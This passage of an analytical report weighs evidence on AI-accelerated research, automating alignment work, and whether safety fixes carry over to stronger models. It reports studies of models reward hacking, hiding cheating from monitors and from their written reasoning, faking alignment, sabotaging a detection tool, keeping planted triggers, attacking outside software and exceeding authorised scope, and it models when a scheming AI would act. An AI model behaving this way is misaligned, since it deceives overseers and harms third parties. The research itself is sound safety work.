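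Full access to the evidence would still have left questions open. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. METR and Anthropic also disagree about what the evidence means for Anthropic's commitments. METR finds it "plausible" that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

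### Whether the findings answer the sceptics

Progress could double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose the feedback loop is half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Each improvement then leads to a second one half as large, which leads to a third one a quarter as large, and so on. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ and the rest, is twice the original improvement. If companies kept adding researchers and chips at the old rate, progress would settle at twice its old pace.

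By the same reasoning, if the loop has strength x, where 1 is the point at which progress sustains itself, the pace settles at 1/(1−x) times its old level. This lets us compare METR's results with Naam's estimate, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Pace relative to the old one | Implied strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (METR's lowest analysis) | 0.09 | 11 |
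| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.9 (METR's highest analysis) | 0.66 | 1.5 |

Naam's estimate corresponds to a pace of only 1.1 to 1.25 times the old one, so METR's main result is evidence against it. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the loop would still need to be only about 2.4 times stronger to reach the threshold for an explosion. The pooled figure for all developers also implies a stronger loop than Naam's estimate does, and only the lowest of METR's analyses supports his estimate. His broader claim that an explosion was not yet under way still holds, because every row in the table is below the threshold.

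These calculations probably understate the strength of the loop if it has grown recently, because the pace of progress takes time to settle and the scores would not yet fully reflect the latest models' effect on research. The calculations could also overstate it, because the index measures progress on well-specified tasks, and a company can get better at benchmarks without getting equally better at research.

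The economists' conclusions are easier to reconcile with METR's report. In September they estimated that the loop was below the threshold but getting stronger, and a doubled pace fits that. They also expected rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check before progress on the rest, and METR's caveat about messy work can be read that way. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent groups, because Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

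METR has not answered their questions about bottlenecks. The public evidence covers the past year, when computing power kept growing, so it cannot show what would happen if that growth slowed. Anthropic may have found a way around the limits on experiments, or it may not have reached them yet. Its redactions include the analysis that might distinguish these possibilities.

Thorstad's objection is in a similar position. Lorica is right that the absence of obvious bottlenecks matters, but diminishing returns can set in quickly after a good year. One unusually good year of AI research is too short a period to estimate β.

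### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic's pace of progress over the next year will be evidence of how strong the loop is. If the loop is steady and below the threshold, and companies keep adding staff and chips at the usual rate, progress should level off near twice the old pace. If the loop is near or above the threshold, the pace should keep rising, perhaps to three or four times the old one by the autumn of 2027. A return to around 1.3 times the old pace would support the sceptics and suggest that Mythos and its successors were a temporary speed-up.

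Measuring the pace of progress may not be enough. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so an estimate of 2.5 next year would be hard to tell from no change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term *recursive criticality* for the point at which improvements begin to amplify each other, and argues that a system can pass that point before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur without recursive criticality, for instance if a company simply becomes better at research. Measuring this feedback directly would therefore be more useful than watching the pace of progress.

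An AI company already uses its new models internally before releasing them, so it could test this by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams for a few weeks while the others keep the old one. It could then compare the outcome with the economists' calculation that research productivity rises about 15% for every point the new model adds to the index. The company would have to judge research by its results rather than by lines of code. A few weeks might be too short for that, but even an imprecise estimate would be better evidence than a poll on Slack.

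To test whether computing power is the bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a large AI workforce would not achieve much either. Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Nobody outside the companies has data on how much they spend on agents, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. It has not said how large that share is now.

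Evidence from outside the laboratories would help show whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks that are easy to check. A note by Cunningham and Nate Rush, listed on METR's research site, begins to examine whether AI has sped up public discoveries in hacking, mathematics and algorithms. Faster discovery would be hard to dismiss as a change in benchmarks. But mathematical discoveries are also easy to check, so a rise in mathematics alone would be weak evidence of how well AI does messier research.

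Figures like METR's for other developers would also help. If OpenAI and Google were accelerating by about as much as Anthropic, METR's lower pooled estimate would probably reflect benchmark tuning or a lack of data on their unreleased models. If only Anthropic were accelerating, the cause might be particular to the company. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Another company analysis with the key evidence removed would add little, unless outside researchers could examine the same data and say publicly where they disagreed.

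Some of these measurements could take most of a year, and the pace may change in the meantime. In the earlier example, three corrections fit into the gap at METR's estimate of 1.9, but only one would fit if the pace doubled again while researchers were still measuring it.

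## Whether AI systems can do the alignment work in the time available

The earlier counts of corrections are based on a cycle of four months, however good AI becomes at research. That may be too pessimistic, because AI systems that help build better models could also help diagnose faults, write new training data and test fixes.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to pursue this idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI reasoned that people could not reliably supervise such systems, so training on human feedback would stop working. The team would therefore build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview,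 adds that this researcher had to be trustworthy, which is most of the difficulty. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share.

OpenAI still has a version of the plan to use AI for alignment research. In September 2026, it wrote that the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that developers cannot count on understanding AI deeply before they start to use early AGI systems. Its author expects to "muddle through" anyway, because some known technique would probably reveal a dangerously misaligned system before it did unrecoverable harm. According to *Training AI to do alignment research*, many AI companies' main plan is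 to automate safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement, which many safety experts fear, will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

### How much AI labour can shorten a correction cycle

In the earlier example, the gap was 24 months at the old pace. At ten times that pace it shrank to 2.4 months, too short for a four-month correction. Suppose instead that AI speeds up three of those four months of work as much as it speeds up capabilities, while the remaining month still takes a month.

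| Pace of progress | Calendar time across the gap | Length of a cycle | Complete cycles | Complete cycles if AI cannot shorten them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months | 4 months | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the old pace | 12 months | 2.5 months | 4 | 3 |
| Ten times the old pace | 2.4 months | 1.3 months | 1 | 0 |

At ten times the old pace, developers complete one correction instead of none. More AI labour would not help much, because the month that AI cannot shorten now takes up more than three quarters of the cycle. If AI sped up the rest another tenfold, the cycle would still last 1.03 months, and two corrections would fit. Halving that month instead would allow three. So once AI does most of the research, the number of corrections depends mainly on the part of the cycle that AI cannot shorten.

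The main training run is the clearest example of a step that takes time. Developers have to repeat it when a fault comes from pre-training and they can't fix it afterwards. Some faults, like the goblins, also take time to appear, and others may show up only after an agent has worked on a task for days. People then need time to read the results and decide whether to believe them. A company could save that time by letting AI approve its own fixes, but then nobody would be checking the AI.

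### Faults that a test can measure

Anthropic has tested how quickly AI can do some of the alignment work that can be sped up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten familiar failures, including deception, reward hacking, invented facts and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried before its next attempt.

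The researchers designed the score to be hard to cheat. It combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used the benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The evaluation also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

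The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and did better on almost every comparison in an audit that used adversarial conversations. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Anthropic's narrow training against blackmail had the same weakness.

The researchers also paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose fixes for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

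Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and could not improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and computing power, might also have done better. But the agents' unfair advantage is relevant here because it consisted of many rounds of trial and error in two days.

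A smaller experiment came closer to what developers would need during a takeoff. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for so little time, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the team did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

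AI may already be able to shorten the search for a fix from months to days when a good test for the fault exists. However, people had chosen the ten failures, and nearly all the tests came from earlier research. Neither experiment measured how long it takes to notice a new fault or work out how to test for it.

### Questions that no test can settle

The same model did much worse when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions.

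The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with ideas much like those in the original papers, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers, whom the agents had asked for criticism, found many of the flaws that the human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

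Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual progress, are on the team. Even so, the rejections were clear-cut, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The result may soon be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models on more papers.

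Alignment needs both kinds of work. Finding a better way to train a model not to deceive people is now partly a matter of improving scores. Working out whether a model that scores well is honest is much more like the research the agents did badly.

### Whether relying on AI is reckless

Michael Dickens objects to any version of the plan to have AI solve alignment. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, he argues that companies which expect AI to solve alignment are admitting that they cannot solve it themselves. He says this leaves them facing a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has ever used, when failure could kill everyone. He compares this to NASA planning a moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking, and taking comfort that its wooden rockets are now made of oak instead of maple.

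He can understand the defence that other companies would build superintelligence with even worse methods, though he rejects it. He resents that companies do not say this in their published plans. He thinks governments would find it easier to take the danger seriously if companies called their plans frighteningly risky and asked for a global halt.

His criticism of the companies' public statements is fair. His argument is weaker as a prediction that the method will fail, because a problem of unknown difficulty may turn out to be easier than people fear. The Anthropic experiments have also tested the method a little, although only on faults researchers already knew how to measure.

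*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the best case for trying. It defines an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product, as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence could do that research too. So if human researchers could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP and use it to speed up the remaining work. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they could not align a superintelligence on their own.

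This is a good reason to prefer AI help to human labour alone, but not a reason to reject Dickens's wish that nobody build superintelligence until they can prove it safe. Carlsmith would welcome more time, but he doubts that countries will agree to a long global halt and does not think anyone should count on one. He also says that frantically automating alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous. The two therefore agree about more than the titles of their pieces suggest, and disagree mainly about whether to plan for the case where no halt happens.

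### Safety research that is wrong and looks right

A model with hidden aims might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the research could mislead developers even without sabotage. They are concerned about work that has no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable model.

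If people train an AI system by rewarding research they approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they do not notice. Some may be errors that no human would make, so reviewers might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the purpose of the test to the model being tested. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

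Even sound studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. AI systems that share the same training are likely to share assumptions, possibly without anyone knowing which ones.

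Current models give some reason to worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. In the Anthropic experiments, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to hide a forbidden method from the monitor. This cheating did not affect the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that a system that cared more about its score might try much harder to avoid being caught.

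Yudkowsky and Wentworth have a related worry, which *Training AI to do alignment research* summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Developers want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it, so they may only be able to train it to repeat their own bad ideas. The Anthropic results partly support this. When the agents worked on stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from an earlier paper. But the agents still beat the human ideas because they could use the score to see which versions worked, which they could not have done without a reliable score.

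Carlsmith accepts that this is the hardest part. He is fairly optimistic about research that experiments can check, but much less so about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. An overall case that a system is safe is partly conceptual. He therefore wants to automate the experimental work with AI first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

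Physicists who do not know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result in the field with help from an AI system that has never seen the answer. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find ones they had missed. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems good enough for alignment research might not be schemers, particularly if they resemble today's. If they were, he would accept an option he calls scary and use them only for work that people could check very thoroughly, and only for as long as it took to rule out scheming in their successors.

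This is a sensible programme, and Bowkis and colleagues propose several similar experiments. Its weakness is that a method that helps people find planted mistakes may not help them find the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

### Whether alignment research would keep up

The shorter cycles in the table rest on the generous assumption that AI speeds up the compressible part of alignment work as much as it speeds up capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that a company can measure capabilities by results as plain as revenue and try again after a failure, but must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether a system is aligned. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate no matter how hard people work on alignment. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, also expects capabilities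 to speed up more, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind as its remaining problems take longer to test.

In the example, a modest imbalance is enough to prevent developers from completing even one correction. If capabilities advanced at ten times the old pace but AI only doubled the speed of the alignment work that can be sped up, a correction would take 2.5 months, while the gap would last 2.4 months.

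Carlsmith notes, however, that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research, so a shortage of chips might slow capabilities more. A company could also help alignment keep up by giving it a larger share of its chips and AI labour. But OpenAI reportedly failed to supply the computing power it promised for alignment in 2023, which is a reason not to assume that companies will do this under competitive pressure.

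### What would settle the dispute

Kirgis and colleagues' tests could be adapted to alignment. Researchers who had answered an alignment question but not yet published could give the question to each new generation of models and grade the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test of whether people can catch bad safety research, in which one team prompts an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation from what researchers knew about the previous one. If its predictions were accurate, developers could build tests for those failures before they appeared.

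These tests would show how good the research is, but not whether it is fast enough. To measure speed, companies could publish the dates on which they noticed each serious fault, found its cause, changed the training and confirmed the fix. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI helps equally with alignment, a cycle that used to take four months should now take about two and a half, since one month of it cannot be shortened. If it still takes four, AI labour is not yet giving developers the extra corrections that the plan assumes, and they would need to slow capabilities progress to get them. In the example, slowing from ten times the old pace to twice the old pace would raise the number of corrections from one to four.

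## Whether fixes that work on weaker systems hold on stronger ones

Extra corrections help developers only if they keep working on more capable models. If a fix visibly fails before the model can do serious harm, the developer can try again. If nobody notices the failure, the developer carries the fault into later models while believing it is gone. People who trust trial and error therefore have to show that fixes usually carry over, or that people usually notice in time when a fix fails. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the failure that matters to appear only at the critical try.

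Suppose a fix has a one-in-ten chance of failing in each new generation of models, and testers catch four out of five failures. Over six generations, the chance that at least one failure goes unnoticed is about 11%. If testers catch only half of the failures, the chance rises to about 26%, even though the fix fails just as often. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether training that removes a fault from the test results also removes it from the model.

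### Fixes that removed the symptom

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that made a fault harder to see. OpenAI was training a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, on programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The model learnt to reward hack, meaning it got high scores in ways the designers had not intended, such as making the program exit before the tests could run. It often stated such plans openly in its reasoning. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the cheating when it read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it read the actions alone.

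The obvious correction was to penalise the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Light penalties helped, but under heavier ones the model stopped writing down its intention and went on cheating in many tasks, so the developers lost their best way of detecting it. The researchers recommended leaving the reasoning unpenalised and using it only for monitoring, with a separate model to tidy it up before users see it. Developers who do this give up a quick improvement in scores but keep a way to check whether later corrections work.

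Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in ways nobody rewarded. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew it could cheat on. Once it had learnt to cheat, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses to a simple question about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

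Ordinary safety training, with human feedback on chat-like requests, made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Anthropic had previously seen the same difference between chat and agentic settings with blackmail.

Three remedies did better. The first was to stop the model from cheating, which requires detecting the cheating. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to be a rule-breaker.

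Inoculation prompting also fails to remove all misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested it along with two other common remedies, diluting harmful training data with good data and training on good data afterwards. All three did well on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

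The effects were larger with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation misbehaved in less than 0.4% of standard tests, but with 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. In models trained with inoculation prompting, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the original could trigger the misbehaviour. Training on answers the model had written itself, which is closer to what companies do, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

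These experiments used small amounts of deliberately bad data, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour overall. The findings still make it hard to rely on a clean test result, because a more capable model will work in settings its developers never tried, and some of those may resemble the part of its training that went wrong.

### One fix on models of different sizes

Researchers have directly tested whether fixes carry over by applying the same fix to models of several sizes, mostly open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The results differ from one fix to another.

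Some fixes work less well on larger models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two ways of training on pairs of better and worse answers, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With the standard method, larger models were much less safe. With a version that introduced the training examples in stages, safety stayed about the same across sizes, and the models responded harmfully to 2% to 8% of unfamiliar requests. The gap between the two methods was 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 29 for the largest. Each size had only one training run, so the exact figures could be partly due to chance, but anyone who tested only the smallest model would have thought the choice of method hardly mattered.

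Other fixes hold on larger models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections about safety to the text used to pretrain models. Models trained this way, ranging from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than models that received safety training only after pretraining.

A fix can also work on a model of one size but less well on smaller and larger ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word and taught a model, before its main safety training, that AI systems misbehave only in the situation the word describes. They then trained the model on dangerous advice labelled with that word. When the word was absent, a treated 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice about 32 percentage points less often than an untreated one. The method did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion,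 it reduced broader misbehaviour but made little difference to the risky advice.

The researchers had tuned their settings on the middle model, so the results may show only that each size needs its own tuning. But a developer who must retune a fix for every generation needs a reliable test and time to use it, and a fast takeoff would make both scarce. Using more of the special text did not help either, because misbehaviour started to rise again above 300 million words or word fragments. Misbehaviour could also be triggered without the invented word. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%.

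In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asked how the effort needed to correct a model changes with its size. He modeled the effort as B = a × N^α, where N is the size of the model and *a* is a constant. If α (alpha) is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, correcting the model takes an ever larger share of the developer's resources. He applied one training recipe to seven Qwen2.5 models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and measured the computing power needed to reduce each fault to a fixed level.

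For risky statements about matters such as seeking power, α was 0.48, so the largest model, 144 times the size of the smallest, needed about 11 times as much computing power to correct. For false answers, the computing power needed hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user has stated, α was about 0.83, which implies about 62 times the computing power, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the computing power needed grew more slowly than model size. Larger models were also more sycophantic before correction, so a fault can become more common and still take fairly little computing power to correct.

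On these figures a developer could keep up, but α itself seemed to rise with size. When Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, α for risky statements rose from 0.48 to 0.71, and a curved fit put it close to 1 for the largest models. A made-up example shows why results from small models can be misleading. Suppose the effort needed to correct a model has one part that starts at 100 units and grows with the square root of model size N, and another that starts at 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. The faster-growing part makes up 1% of the total in the smallest model, too little to notice, but 56% in a model a thousand times larger.

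Canale also planted a hidden fault, a phrase that triggered abusive responses from the model. When the safety training included the phrase, between 128 and 256 examples removed the fault at every size he tried, up to 14 billion parameters. When it did not, the fault survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The setup was artificial, because he stored the fault in a separate component that the training could counteract but not edit, and he makes no claim about the leading models. Still, the same training either worked quickly or mostly failed depending on whether the person applying it knew the phrase. Similarly, Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that faults of this kind survived safety training best in their largest models, and that training against them could teach a model to hide the trigger.

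Size may not be the best measure of progress. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, though in most families of open models the larger ones were easier to attack. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on harmful data and found no clear relationship between their size and how far the damage spread. The two newest models were affected least. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue misbehaviour already under way in a transcript, and found that release date predicted the result better than size. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to continue about 91% of the time, and the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5 about 76%.

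Newer models' better scores give some support to trial and error, since they suggest that developers learn from one generation to the next. But newer models also benefit from new fixes, so the scores do not show that the old fixes still work.

### Successive models in 2026

Companies' measurements of their own leading models bear more directly on the question, because those models would be in use during a takeoff. Anthropic's results for 2026 are mixed. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had a "comparably low rate of overall misaligned behavior" to Opus 4.5, with some increases. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the company called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic describing the alignment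 risk from Opus 4.8 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

A stronger model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous, because each incident can do more damage. If the rate of misbehavior halves while the harm per incident triples, expected harm rises by half. Fixes therefore have to become more effective as capability rises. Some measures can also get worse while others improve. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented factual claims slightly more often.

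OpenAI reported a much larger improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than two months apart. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the test of falsified data.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
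| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking task | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

Both models took the same tests, so comparing them is fairer than comparing results from documents published at different times. OpenAI has changed its tests often. It designed the hacking test after the Hugging Face break-in, and it went from tracking 6 kinds of misbehaviour in coding tasks to tracking 11. Nearly three weeks after the launch, it updated some of the alignment tests and published new results for Astra. These figures therefore can't be combined with those for earlier models into a single trend.

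If the improvement is real, it is the best recent evidence for trial and error, since OpenAI would have corrected a serious fault in a more capable model within weeks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that such an improvement is implausible, because both models probably had similar training and the improvement would have required methods that OpenAI had not used on Sol. That is speculation, since outsiders cannot see the training. OpenAI attributes the gains to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

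OpenAI's own findings give better reasons for doubt. It identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by examining the model's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 cases to 34 could therefore be due to misbehaviour that is harder to spot, as in the 2025 experiment. Astra also seemed aware that it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases for both models, Astra still had 57% fewer serious cases of misbehaviour than Sol. That answers part of the objection, though Transformer points out that Astra may be aware of being tested more often than the 9.6% figure suggests, since it writes down less of its thinking.

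A test that OpenAI did not design gave a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident, to see whether the model would attack outside software projects to get what it needed. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the institute later compared Astra with Sol, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

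Part of that difference may be skill, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. But Astra's perfect score on the test of staying within its authorised target evidently did not mean that it would do so elsewhere. The correction does not seem to have held for long. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did catch that failure before release, which is how trial and error should work.

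### The argument that failures will grow gradually

None of these fixes worked perfectly on one model and then failed completely on the next. Some alignment researchers think this will continue because, like Christiano in 2022, they expect each generation to be close to the last. An alignment technique that has worked for years is unlikely to stop working after one more training run, particularly a short run that adds a little to a large model. If a run did ruin a model, people would probably notice straight away.

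They also expect the harm from failures to grow gradually. A failure today might leak someone's private data, and a later one might shut down a hospital or a bank. Many such steps would come before a failure that could kill everyone, and developers could learn at each step which techniques were working. For all of these failures to stay hidden, a model would need an aim that no smaller success could satisfy, and it would have to be willing to let a later model act on that aim. Researchers who hold this view do not claim that alignment will succeed by default. They think that if developers are failing, the failures will be visible and increasingly bad long before one could kill everyone.

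A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions alone doesn't predict failure. But unlike the machine, a misaligned AI system might have a reason to behave differently when conditions change.

### The reply that incentives can change suddenly

A model's abilities can grow smoothly while its best course of action changes abruptly. Suppose a model has a hidden aim that its training failed to remove. Let p be its chance of succeeding if it acts on the aim, G the value it places on success, and C the loss it would suffer if caught. Acting is better for the model than not acting if p × G > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p > C/(G + C).

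If G is 4 and C is 6, the model should act only when its chance of success is above 60%. Suppose that chance rises by 15 points per generation, from 10% in the first to 70% in the fifth. The model behaves well for four generations, and its developers record four successes for their alignment method. It acts in the fifth, although its abilities have not jumped and training has not changed its aim. Continuity in the training does not protect anyone here, because the fix never worked and the model behaved well only while its chance of success was too low.

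If models learn to hide their aims well before they could take control, researchers could study only the models that hide their scheming poorly, and a method that works on those might fail on the others. If a fix made the signs of scheming disappear, researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped scheming or had become slightly better at concealing it.

However, the reply holds only if the model keeps the same aim across generations, wants nothing it could get sooner, and judges its chances well. If it sometimes overestimated its chances by 25 percentage points, it would occasionally act in the third generation, when it would more likely than not fail and be caught. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait like this, and people discovered what they had done within days. But clumsy attempts by today's models are weak evidence about models with better judgement, and punishing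 such attempts in training could itself favour patience.

In the British tests, Astra's behaviour changed greatly while its abilities stayed the same. When the institute's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, a thirtieth of the earlier rate. This shows that developers cannot predict behaviour from ability alone. It is good news that the instruction worked so well, and the result doesn't show that Astra was waiting for an opportunity.

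On balance, gradual progress should let developers see faults coming when a model has no reason to hide them, as with carelessness or invented facts. This argument is much weaker for faults that a model can conceal, because gradual progress then gives people extra attempts at a fix only if some models reveal the fault early.

### An experiment to tell the two apart

The two views lead to different predictions, and researchers could test them by changing a model's opportunities and its abilities separately. They could plant a hidden aim in a model, apply a standard correction, and confirm that the model passes the usual tests. Without changing the model, they would then give it a series of chances to pursue the aim, each more likely to succeed than the last. They would then repeat the series on more capable models given the same aim and correction.

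If the continuity argument is right, misbehaviour should rise gradually as its chances of success improve, and the clumsier attempts should give warning. If the reply is right, the rate should stay near zero and then jump once those chances pass some threshold. The threshold might also change from one model to the next, which would show whether warnings from weaker models arrive earlier or later as ability grows.

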